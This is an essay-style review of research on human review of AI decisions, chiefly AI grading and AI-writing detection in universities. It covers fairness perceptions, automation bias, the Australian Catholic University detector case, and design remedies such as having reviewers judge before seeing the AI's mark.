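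Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked people about the decision-maker as well as the decision. They argue that common fairness questions, such as whether someone was treated with respect, don't show what people think of whoever is deciding. So they measured the decision-maker's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in the model by Mayer and colleagues.

The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to tourists about an AI system Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Most thought AI would be good at processing data. Eight said civil servants could correct its errors, and eight thought civil servants would be willing to consider all the circumstances of a case.

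Yurrita and colleagues then ran an experiment with 223 participants. Some read that the municipality would use a fully automated system, while others read that a person would also be involved. Adding a person raised perceived ability and benevolence. It probably raised perceived integrity too, but that result came from an unplanned analysis. The experiment also varied the type of model and whether its data were public, but neither had a clear effect of its own.

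People who saw the decision-maker as more able and more principled also thought the process was fairer. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that adding a person makes the process seem fairer by improving these views of the decision-maker. It isn't certain which perception influences the other, since people who like a procedure may think better of whoever runs it, and earlier research on human decisions found influence in both directions.

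If they are right, the lecturer's signature should help only when students think it makes the marking more competent or more principled. A student who has heard that lecturers approve everything has little reason to think so. Students also don't always prefer human judgement. In a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020), which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite, students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a human committee. Those students probably wouldn't feel reassured if the committee could change the algorithm's decisions.

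### Reasons and appeals

In the 2023 experiment, the chance to appeal made decisions seem fairer, but human oversight made no clear difference. The ability of the person affected to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered is called contestability.

The later study's interviews suggest why an appeal might matter more than oversight. Six of the 21 landlords said that an AI system couldn't consider context or let people argue their case. One said that owners might lie to a civil servant, but should still have a chance "to at least defend and argue".

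When a civil servant checks an AI's work in a back office, a landlord who wants to dispute the decision has no chance to argue with the reviewer. Similarly, a student whose lecturer approves her mark before she sees it can't explain to the lecturer what she meant by an answer. An appeal lets her do this. She can also use it herself, so she doesn't have to take the university's word that someone checked her mark.

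Yurrita and colleagues argue that if a decision seems unfair because people doubt the decision-maker's ability, a better appeals process might not help much, and the organisation should change who or what decides.

Giving people reasons for a decision can matter more than having a person make it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 people in Germany rated official letters about refugee placement, daycare and admission to a master's degree in psychology. Half read letters with a human signature, and the rest read letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also varied in how much they explained, from no explanation to reasons specific to the applicant.

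People rated the signed letters 0.58 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the letters gave no reasons. The gap shrank to about 0.17 points when the letters explained the facts behind the particular decision. For university admission, it was only 0.06 points and not statistically significant.

Individual reasons raised the scores of human decisions too, but they raised those of automated decisions more. Averaged over the three settings, an automated decision with individual reasons scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision without any. On this evidence, a rejected applicant might prefer an automated decision with individual reasons to an admissions tutor's decision without them.

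Henning and Langenbach compared decisions by people with decisions by machines, so their experiment can't show how applicants would react to an automated decision that a person had reviewed. It does show that there are ways to make an automated decision seem fairer other than having a person sign off on it, and that these may work better.

One version of the letter said only that the decision followed "the applicable regulations", with no information about the applicant's own case. People still rated it fairer than a letter with no explanation. For university admissions with a human signature, it did as well as a letter giving individual reasons. So a vague sentence about human review could probably make a decision seem fairer too.

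### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies differed in what they let people compare. Waldman and Martin showed each person 30 descriptions, some with an overseer and some without, so the overseer stood out. In an experiment by Nagtegaal, described by Yurrita and colleagues, participants who saw the options side by side preferred a person working with an algorithm for complex tasks. The preference disappeared when each participant saw only one option. A student who gets a single set of results is closer to the participants who saw one option, because she doesn't see what the university would have done without a reviewer.

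This can't be the whole explanation, since Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found an effect even though each participant saw only one arrangement. But they told participants how much analysis the human decision-maker did. They also told those who saw the fully automated version that nobody could override the computer, which may have alarmed people who wouldn't otherwise have thought about it. "Your mark has been reviewed by a member of staff" is much vaguer and leaves students to guess how much checking took place.

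Oversight helped most for the most important decisions, the opposite of what Waldman and Martin expected. Compared with notice alone, an overseer added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services. For school funding the gain was nine points, and for deciding which potholes to fix it was about two, which could easily be chance.

By analogy, students might care a lot about human review for final exams and hardly at all for weekly homework. The trial by Orgill and colleagues found a difference between practice and exams that is consistent with this. But the decisions in Waldman and Martin ranged in importance from potholes to prison and medical care, and we can only guess where a degree result would fall in that range.

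It is less clear how much people's trust depends on getting the result they want. Legal research by Tom Tyler and others, which Waldman and Martin review, suggests that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the procedure was fair. Later studies of courts have challenged this, finding that people who disagree with a ruling tend to think the court less legitimate. If the later studies are right, a student who fails may not care that a lecturer confirmed the mark. She might even resent the mark more because the lecturer reached the same result as the AI.

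The main experiments on adding a reviewer can't show whether review increases trust among people who receive a decision, because no participant received one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described procedures without saying how any case turned out. They also asked people whether they would want each procedure used if the decision affected them personally, and the answers were much the same as for the general public. But it is easier to stay calm when imagining a decision about oneself than when receiving one. Waldman and Martin gave overall error rates but did not tell any participants that they had been wrongly kept in prison.

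### How large the effect is

Where human review helps, the effect seems modest. If we use the spread of ratings that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed in their calculations, fairness ratings are about 0.36 standard deviations higher when a person always does their own assessment than when the computer is used alone. This means that a randomly chosen person who had read about the human reviewer would give a higher rating than one who had read about the computer alone about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the reviewer made no difference. If the reviewer only sometimes does their own assessment, the figure is about 54%.

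The fully automated decisions scored 4.64 out of 7, above the midpoint of the scale, so adding a reviewer made a procedure that people already found acceptable seem somewhat fairer. Ratings in the German experiment were generally lower, perhaps partly because people there read actual decisions, including a refusal of a daycare place.

There is less evidence on whether people trust reviewed AI as much as an unaided human. In both of the larger experiments on oversight, a computer with substantial human involvement scored higher than people deciding alone. Yet in the Arizona research, students trusted a professor less once they knew AI was used in grading. Perhaps students see AI as an extra check when a person still does the full job, but as a shortcut when the AI does that job instead. A university that replaces hand marking with reviewed AI marking risks appearing to take a shortcut, even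 if its reviewers are careful.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from real decisions. The experiments on adding a reviewer used imaginary cases and mostly asked members of the public, many recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The studies with students used real coursework, but one gave feedback without a mark, another introduced AI grades after the assistants had already graded the projects, and the third was an optional exercise for a little extra credit. Premise 3 therefore has some support as a claim about first impressions of a procedure. Little is known about how students react to a reviewed mark that decides whether they graduate.

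A university could test fairly cheaply, and without misleading anyone, whether students trust an AI-proposed mark more when they are told that a lecturer has reviewed it. Lecturers would review every AI mark, but only a random half of the results emails would mention the review. Every email would need to say that AI proposed the mark, because otherwise only the students told about the review would know that AI was involved.

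## Whether the added trust is deserved, and who takes the blame

A single sentence about an overseer was enough to make people rate decisions as more legitimate. This already casts doubt on the fourth premise in the case for human review, that trust depends on whether review actually improves decisions.

### More confidence, slightly worse predictions

In one experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both how willing people were to rely on an algorithm and how accurate the results were. They asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, family background and how many friends were not going to college.

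Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two estimates for a given student never differed by more than two percentiles. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimate as they received it, while the other 184 could change it first. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

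| | Had to submit the estimate | Could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their predictions (out of 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Letting people change the model's estimates made them more willing to use it and more confident in the result, but it also increased their prediction error by 0.6 percentiles, or about 3%. That increase is small, but it means the extra confidence was not justified by any gain in accuracy.

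Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But they changed the worst quarter, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, less often than the others (60% compared with 64%). When they did change one of these, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. They also made smaller changes to the model's estimates than to the human ones, even though the two were nearly identical.

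The task made large errors very hard to find. Participants had the same information as the model, and a large error usually meant that a student had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, which nothing in the profile would reveal. A lecturer with an exam script is better able to find errors, because the script often contains the evidence that a mark is wrong. So the experiment is a good model of human review only when reviewers have no more information than the AI.

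The participants were also unusual. Their average age was 24, and 54% were students at ETH Zurich, a leading technical university. They got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment. Feedback might have taught them to intervene less, although lecturers who review marks rarely get much either. Experts might have made better changes, but Sele and Chugunova cite earlier research suggesting that experts follow algorithms less than other people do, which could have made the predictions worse.

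The biggest limitation for premise 4 is that the participants were in the lecturer's position, not the student's. The experiment shows that people rely on an algorithm more readily when they can overrule it themselves, but not how the students whose results they predicted would have felt about being judged this way.

The finding about willingness goes back to 2018, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. People in that research chose between the algorithm and their own unaided judgement, so overconfidence could have put them off the algorithm. Sele and Chugunova removed that explanation by borrowing the prediction task but offering another person's estimate as the alternative.

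Together, the two studies suggest that an override button can help sell a grading system to a university whether or not lecturers use the button well.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments have made a similar mistake on a larger scale. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and material about risk-assessment tools used in American courts and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the decision-maker's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

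Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Some follow the algorithm too readily. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Others overrule it in harmful ways. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

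Green doubts that better training would fully solve this. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He thinks judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one.

His second claim is that requiring oversight does harm because it reassures people about systems they should have rejected. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

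Green sees a contradiction in this. The score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and if it never does, judges have no reason to look at it. He argues that a court that didn't trust COMPAS on its own had little evidence for trusting it under a judge's oversight.

He proposes to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and gives evidence that any planned human oversight works. If it can't, it doesn't use the algorithm.
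2. The agency publishes this justification, and can't start using the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

A university could do something similar. It would test how many errors its lecturers corrected and how many they introduced when reviewing AI-proposed marks. Before any student received such a mark, the university would publish the results, and a body that included students would vote on whether to go ahead.

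People can sometimes correct an algorithm's errors, so Green's first claim is too strong if it means that they can't oversee algorithms at all. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. More recently, recruiters in Denmark who chose from an AI's list picked a more gender-balanced group than the AI's top suggestions. Green accepts that better-designed oversight could probably do more, and says that how much more is an open empirical question. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that nobody should assume human review works until it has been tested.

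The second claim is harder to establish because it depends on what agencies would have done otherwise. *Loomis* is a fairly good example, since the court made discretion a condition of using the scores. But a university short of money might buy a grading system even if no one required a reviewer. In that case, a lecturer who corrects even a few more errors than she introduces is better than no reviewer. Green shows that officials have used human discretion to defend their algorithms, but not how many of those algorithms they would have abandoned without it.

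Institutional oversight also can't catch every error that a reviewer can. A committee that approves a grading system in March won't know if the scanner skips a page in June. The public's approval may also be no better informed than a student's trust. Waldman and Martin's results suggest that a public meeting might approve a bad system because someone promises that a person will check it. The demand for evidence is therefore probably the most valuable part of Green's proposal, since without evidence the public could also trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

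### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues build on Green's argument with their charge of "humanwashing", a term modelled on greenwashing. It means describing a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides.

They object partly to the word "loop", because "human in the loop" can suggest that a person has control when they only have information. In remotely controlled machinery, sensors send information to a controller, who sends instructions back. But someone who asks a colleague to keep them "in the loop" only wants information, and usually doesn't expect to act on it. A lecturer who receives the final marks the night before the university releases them is in the loop in the second sense, but students would probably assume the first.

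Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" should ask whether the person helps to train the system or to make decisions. If the person helps to make decisions, the next questions are what effect they have and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

A university that has never counted how many errors its lecturers correct would fail this test, even if the lecturers were excellent. That seems right as a judgement of the university's publicity, because it shouldn't advertise a protection it hasn't checked, but it doesn't show that the lecturers are useless. Wilson and colleagues also argue for the charge without presenting new data on how often organisations do this.

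### The nearest person

If a reviewed decision turns out to be wrong, the reviewer is the obvious person to hold responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having little control over it, and so protects the system and the organisations behind it.

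Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. All three companies that had produced the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

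The detective could have looked for other evidence, and Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough. So someone in a moral crumple zone may deserve some of the blame. The injustice is that no one else is blamed, so the people who chose a system that is nearly always wrong can keep using it.

A university could easily put a lecturer in the same position. If she has 11 seconds per script and signs off a mark of 48 that should have been 62, the mistake is recorded under her name. The university can truthfully say she had full authority to correct it, but someone else chose the software and decided how much time she had.

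### What people decided at Australian Catholic University

Accusations of cheating are a better test than Detroit, because universities have written rules about who decides what. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for Australia's ABC, describes how Australian Catholic University (ACU) used an AI detector. The detector was part of Turnitin, a program many universities use to find plagiarism. It estimates how much of a text came from AI and highlights the suspicious parts.

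According to internal documents that the ABC saw, ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated".

On paper, the detector never decided anything. When it arrived in 2023, ACU's *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* (2023) told staff not to use it as the only evidence for an allegation, because it sometimes flagged honest work. By October 2024, according to ACU's *Academic integrity* page for staff, a case went through these steps:

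1. A lecturer reported the student and attached supporting evidence, which could include the detector's report.
2. An academic integrity officer looked into the case and decided whether there was evidence of misconduct.
3. If so, the officer began a full investigation and contacted the student.

At least two people therefore had to act before the university accused anyone, which makes this human-in-the-loop oversight by any ordinary definition. Under ACU's *Student Academic Integrity and Misconduct Policy*, the officer both decides whether there is evidence of misconduct and imposes the penalty, which can be a mark of zero.

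Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. ACU accused one paramedic student because the detector attributed 84% of an essay to AI. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. The student gave the university dozens of pages of evidence, and other students had to supply notes and their internet search histories. ACU has since stopped asking for these.

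The people who decided to accuse the paramedic student seem mainly to have accepted the detector's score as sufficient. The case was passed on, but nobody seems to have added any evidence before the university asked the student to disprove the accusation.

The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, gave a different account. She said the university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, and dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. If that figure is right, reviewers overruled many accusations. But the students who spoke to the ABC said they had waited months for the university to clear them, which is hard to reconcile with immediate dismissal.

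The numbers are hard to reconcile too. If 90% of nearly 6,000 referrals related to AI, only about 600 didn't. Broadley also said that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. Unless some students referred for using AI were found to have done something else wrong, the other half would be at most about 600 cases. No more than about 600 of the 5,400 AI referrals, or one in nine, would then have ended in a confirmed breach involving AI. Either the ABC's total is much too high, as Broadley suggests, or most of these referrals led to no finding, a different finding or a minor one.

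Waiting for a decision can do harm even if the reviewer eventually gets it right. ACU took six months to clear a final-year nursing student. Meanwhile, her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. Under ACU's current *Student Academic Misconduct Procedure*, which may differ from the one in force at the time, the university automatically withholds a result if an investigation is still open at the end of term. The procedure allows about 30 working days, or roughly six weeks, for the main steps of an investigation.

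Staff shortages seem to have been part of the problem. ACU told one student about high volumes and insufficient staff, and Broadley acknowledged that some investigations had been too slow. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and union official, said that "the buck stops with the person out the front of the class", although staff had little training in AI.

That is close to what Elish describes. The rule against relying on the detector alone protects students if lecturers follow it. If they don't, it lets the university say they broke the rules. However, Bergin doesn't report that ACU disciplined any staff, and Broadley expressed regret on the university's behalf. The accused students suffered more than the staff. They had even less control over the detector than their lecturers, and at first only staff could see its score.

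The University of Melbourne has a similar rule. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the student newspaper Farrago, a tutor says that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper check for AI writing takes about two hours. One student waited four months for an accusation, which rested on inconsistent referencing and a detector score above 50%. The hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of one question, about why the detector might have flagged the essay, and an admission that the detector was unreliable. The university dropped the case the following week.

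We can't tell from these few accounts how often reviewers rely on a detector, especially since wrongly accused students are more likely to talk to a journalist than students who cheated. But the accounts show that a rule requiring more evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone will have time to look for it.

### Why a person might still be owed an answer

Human review could be justified even if a detector were right more often than any lecturer. A university that accused a student of cheating might still owe her a person who would listen to her, explain the decision and answer for it. On this view, the student can help establish whether she cheated, but the university should also have to justify to her the harm it is about to do her.

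The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, already expects some of this of universities. According to the OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct, a university that accuses a student has to prove the accusation. It should show the student the evidence, including any detector report, let them explain how they did the work, and give clear reasons for its findings.

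Listening to an accused student can also improve accuracy, because the student may have evidence that was not available to the detector, such as drafts, notes or an explanation of an odd reference. Sele and Chugunova's participants, by contrast, had no information that the model lacked.

One OIA case shows that a careful reviewer can still fail to consider the student's side. A university gave an autistic student a mark of zero for using AI. In its *AI and academic misconduct* summary, the OIA accepts that the panel had engaged with the essay itself and had not relied only on the detector. But the OIA upheld the complaint because the university hadn't properly considered the student's arguments and evidence, including the essay planning. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative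 AI detection tool* (2025).

In another case, a business student complained that AI had written some of the feedback on a dissertation, and cited a detector as proof. The university denied it. The OIA sided with the university, giving more weight to the marker's account of marking the work than to the detector. This is a good example of answering for a decision, because the marker could describe work they had actually done.

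*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a related criticism of research on human oversight. Researchers usually ask whether the professional using the AI exercises good judgement, but Ji thinks the central question is whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision. A lecturer could correct 70 of 80 wrong marks and still leave students no way to question the other ten.

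Giving reasons is only part of answering for a decision, and a machine can do that part too. In the German experiment with official letters, people rated automated decisions with individual reasons as fairer than human decisions without any. A chatbot could also answer a student's follow-up questions. But a person who made a careless decision can apologise, change it and face consequences. A chatbot could write the apology, but it would face no consequences itself.

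A more serious objection is that if lecturers make an AI's marks less accurate, requiring them to approve every mark gives more students the wrong result so that someone can be held responsible. Few students would accept that for weekly homework, but they might for an accusation of cheating, where a wrong decision can damage a career and the student often knows something the reviewer doesn't.

A reviewer without enough time can't answer for a decision in the way the argument from answerability requires. If a student asks the lecturer with 11 seconds per script why her essay got 48, the lecturer can read it properly and come up with reasons, but the actual reason is that the AI proposed 48 and the lecturer didn't check. The Melbourne hearing was a little better, since someone with authority admitted that the evidence was weak and the university dropped the case. But it came four months after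 the student submitted the essay, and the only question at the hearing required the student to explain the detector's behaviour.

A reviewer without authority fails in a different way. A teaching assistant who can only comment on marks may listen to a student and agree that an essay marked 48 deserved 62. But he can't change the mark, so the student still has no answer from anyone who can. If the university then blames him for the 48, he takes the blame without being answerable in the way that matters to the student.

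Routine approval before results come out is therefore a poor way to meet this demand, even when the reviewer is careful, because the student isn't there to be heard. Meeting each student who disputes a mark would meet it better. If 60 of the 1,000 students asked for half an hour each, the meetings would take 30 hours, far less than reading every script carefully.

The drawback is that confident students are more likely to ask. Green argues that rights to human intervention likewise help only people who know about them and can use them, and only after the harm has begun. Taking the university to court is harder still. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) argues that Adelphi University could probably have avoided a lawsuit by taking a cursory look at the evidence, but warns that most students couldn't mount such a challenge. A university should therefore hear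 every student accused of misconduct before it decides, rather than wait for an appeal.

Even a good hearing holds only some people accountable. An integrity officer can answer for how she judged one essay, but not for the decision to keep using an unreliable detector. According to internal documents described by Bergin, ACU knew about problems with the tool for more than a year before abandoning it. ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) notice announced that staff would lose access to the scores after 17 March 2025. The people who could have made that decision earlier were not at the hearings where students had to explain why the tool had flagged their essays.

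## What makes human review work better

Australian Catholic University withdrew its unreliable detector. A university that wants to keep its AI grading system has to improve human review instead. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly on small tasks with members of the public. Their results suggest which remedies are worth trying, but are a weaker guide to how many more wrong marks a lecturer would catch.

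### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest remedy is to have the lecturer choose a mark before the software shows her the AI's. If she sees the AI's mark first, she may move her own towards it, which psychologists call anchoring, or she may read less of the script. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when someone receives advice before gathering information herself. The advice changes how much she finds out, and in some situations she makes a worse decision than she would have without it. For example, a lecturer who sees a plausible 58 might skip the appendix that would have persuaded her to give a 65.

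Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

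One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the rating and confirming or changing it. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and used nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong.

| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
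|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own judgement correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Experiment 1: decision correct with the AI's rating on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Experiment 2: all three decisions correct with the AI's rating on screen | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Judging first made people's own judgements much more accurate. But most of the advantage disappeared once they saw the wrong rating, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right initially, but only 32 were right at the end, so at least 17 gave up a correct answer.

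Only ten people in that group accepted the AI's wrong rating, so 32 settled on "medium". Similarly, a lecturer who thinks an essay deserves 62 might compromise on 55 after seeing the AI's 48.

In the second experiment, people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 among those who saw it first. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71 respectively. So the AI's error affected people's judgements even in cases that the researchers had deliberately made easy.

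A university that asks for a first judgement but keeps only the final mark loses most of the benefit. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person decide first, the AI offer a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle disagreements. Virginia Tech's admissions process comes close to this if the reader scores each essay before seeing the AI's score.

The drawback is that the lecturer has to mark every script herself, so the AI saves her no time. She may also make more mistakes on scripts the AI would have marked correctly. In the first experiment, 63% of people who had seen the AI's correct ratings of two cases judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided. The second experiment found no such difference.

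A later experiment, *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), had better results. It gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. People who could attempt each puzzle before getting help from ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% for those who had help from the start and 33% for those who had none. They also asked for help about twice as often as those who had it from the start. Because ChatGPT's answers were always correct, the experiment shows that a failed attempt can make people more willing to use good advice, but it didn't test whether they would catch bad advice.

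### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive thinking, such as a delay or a question the reviewer must answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

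Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the table combines them:

| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
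| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Explanations alone helped very little in these cases, as was also true for clinicians.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing steps also made people reject some good advice. Judging from the table, when the AI was correct, people were right about 72% of the time with explanations alone and about 67% with a forcing step. This five-point gap is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, whether the forcing steps help depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the exam's 8% error rate, they would reduce overall accuracy by about three points.

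Forcing steps have other drawbacks. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 scripts adds more than eight hours. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a university that chose software based on lecturers' preferences could easily pick the wrong design. And on the harder task of choosing both which ingredient to replace and the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

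Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested more specific questions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. They asked some people what the plan assumed, others what would happen if a step changed, others both questions, and the rest neither.

People asked to consider the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked to consider changes to it, but none of the prompts was significantly better than having no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants thought the question about changes was more helpful. Adding a reflective question to a university's grading screen may therefore not help.

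Another approach is to make it easier for reviewers to admit uncertainty. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without a financial incentive declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to 7%, and made people more accurate and more willing to override the AI. A lecturer might benefit from a button that sends a difficult script to a colleague, although the experiment didn't test one. The university would have to pay for the colleague's time and any accuracy bonus.

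### Hiding unreliable outputs

If a university knows that its AI often misgrades a certain type of question, it can have lecturers grade that type by hand and hide the AI's marks so that they don't anchor the lecturers' judgment. Confidence-based routing also sends doubtful scripts to lecturers, but it may still show them the AI's marks.

The closest evidence comes from Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants did best on the questions the AI got wrong when they had no AI. The difficulty is that hiding an output also hides correct advice. From their figures, we can estimate when hiding would pay. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy on one type of question. With the AI's suggestion and explanation, people would be right about 72% of the time when the AI was right and 8% when it was wrong. Without it, they would be right about 40% and 49% of the time on the same questions. Hiding the suggestion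 is better when

0.40*a* + 0.49(1 − *a*) > 0.72*a* + 0.08(1 − *a*)

which is true when *a* is below about 56%. So people who struggle with a task should still see advice that is right 60% of the time. A lecturer knows her subject much better than the participants knew their carbohydrates, so for her the threshold would be higher, and the university could reasonably hide more of the AI's marks. It would have to test her unaided marking to know how many.

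Hiding the AI's marks doesn't help with unexpected errors. If the AI usually grades calculations well, the lecturer will still see its mark for the one calculation it grades very inaccurately.

### Training on known failures

General training in AI literacy didn't stop physicians from following a language model's errors in the trial described earlier. Training on the errors a particular AI tends to make might work better because reviewers would know what to check. For example, a lecturer who knows that the AI marks down proofs by contradiction can look for those proofs and check their marks.

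School exam boards train examiners on answers with agreed marks. Examiners at the Welsh exam board WJEC mark eight such answers for each question before they start on real scripts, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*. An examiner who falls short of the standard must stop marking that question until they have discussed the problem with a senior colleague. A university could adapt this by giving each lecturer eight scripts that the AI misgraded and having them explain the errors.

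This training is established practice for people who mark by hand, but that doesn't show whether it helps them catch an AI's errors. It also goes out of date when a software update changes which mistakes the AI makes. Lecturers may keep looking for the old ones, so the university would have to find new examples after each such update. Seeing eight examples of failure could also make lecturers overestimate how often the AI fails and change more correct marks as a result. Including some scripts that the AI graded correctly should reduce that risk.

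### Limits on caseload

Limiting caseload gives reviewers more time for each script and stops them before they are too tired to notice errors. The limit needs to cover both the time per script and the length of a session, because a lecturer with ten minutes per script can still be exhausted by the fortieth.

No single limit on review sessions suits every task, since a calculation takes less time to check than an essay. A university could find its own limit by planting errors at different points in a session. If lecturers catch 60% of the errors planted in the first hour but 35% of those planted in the third, two hours is probably long enough.

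If each lecturer may review at most 60 scripts a day, one lecturer would need 17 working days to review 1,000 scripts. In ten working days, that lecturer could review only 600, and the university would have to find a second lecturer or tell students that nobody reviewed the other 400. If the university sets this limit without adding staff or reducing the number of scripts, lecturers will probably work faster or take scripts home.

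### What graders asked for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people try reviewing an AI's work before asking them how to improve the review process. They held four workshops with a total of 12 people, six computer science students and six psychology researchers, all of whom had graded before. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 short answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

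Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon realised that they couldn't finish this way and that it saved no work. Many felt frustrated, bored or useless. They were also unsure what they were responsible for, and one participant felt bad about lowering students' marks.

Participants then looked for better strategies. Some checked extreme cases, such as answers with full marks or none, because they expected the AI to do worse there. Others looked for students who might fail because the AI had marked them too harshly. One participant who did this found the job more satisfying than the rest of the group did. Some just wanted to check the easiest or most fun answers.

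In a second session, the groups designed their ideal software on paper. They asked for:

- ways to sort and filter answers, for example by mark or by the AI's confidence
- explanations of the AI's marks, or a summary of its general marking policy
- progress bars, and reminders to take breaks or stop
- a clear statement of what the reviewer is responsible for
- contact with other reviewers, including a "Board of Shame" for odd or funny answers

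Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark because it tempted them to grade everything again. One group wanted to separate finding errors from fixing them. Another presented the AI as a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good.

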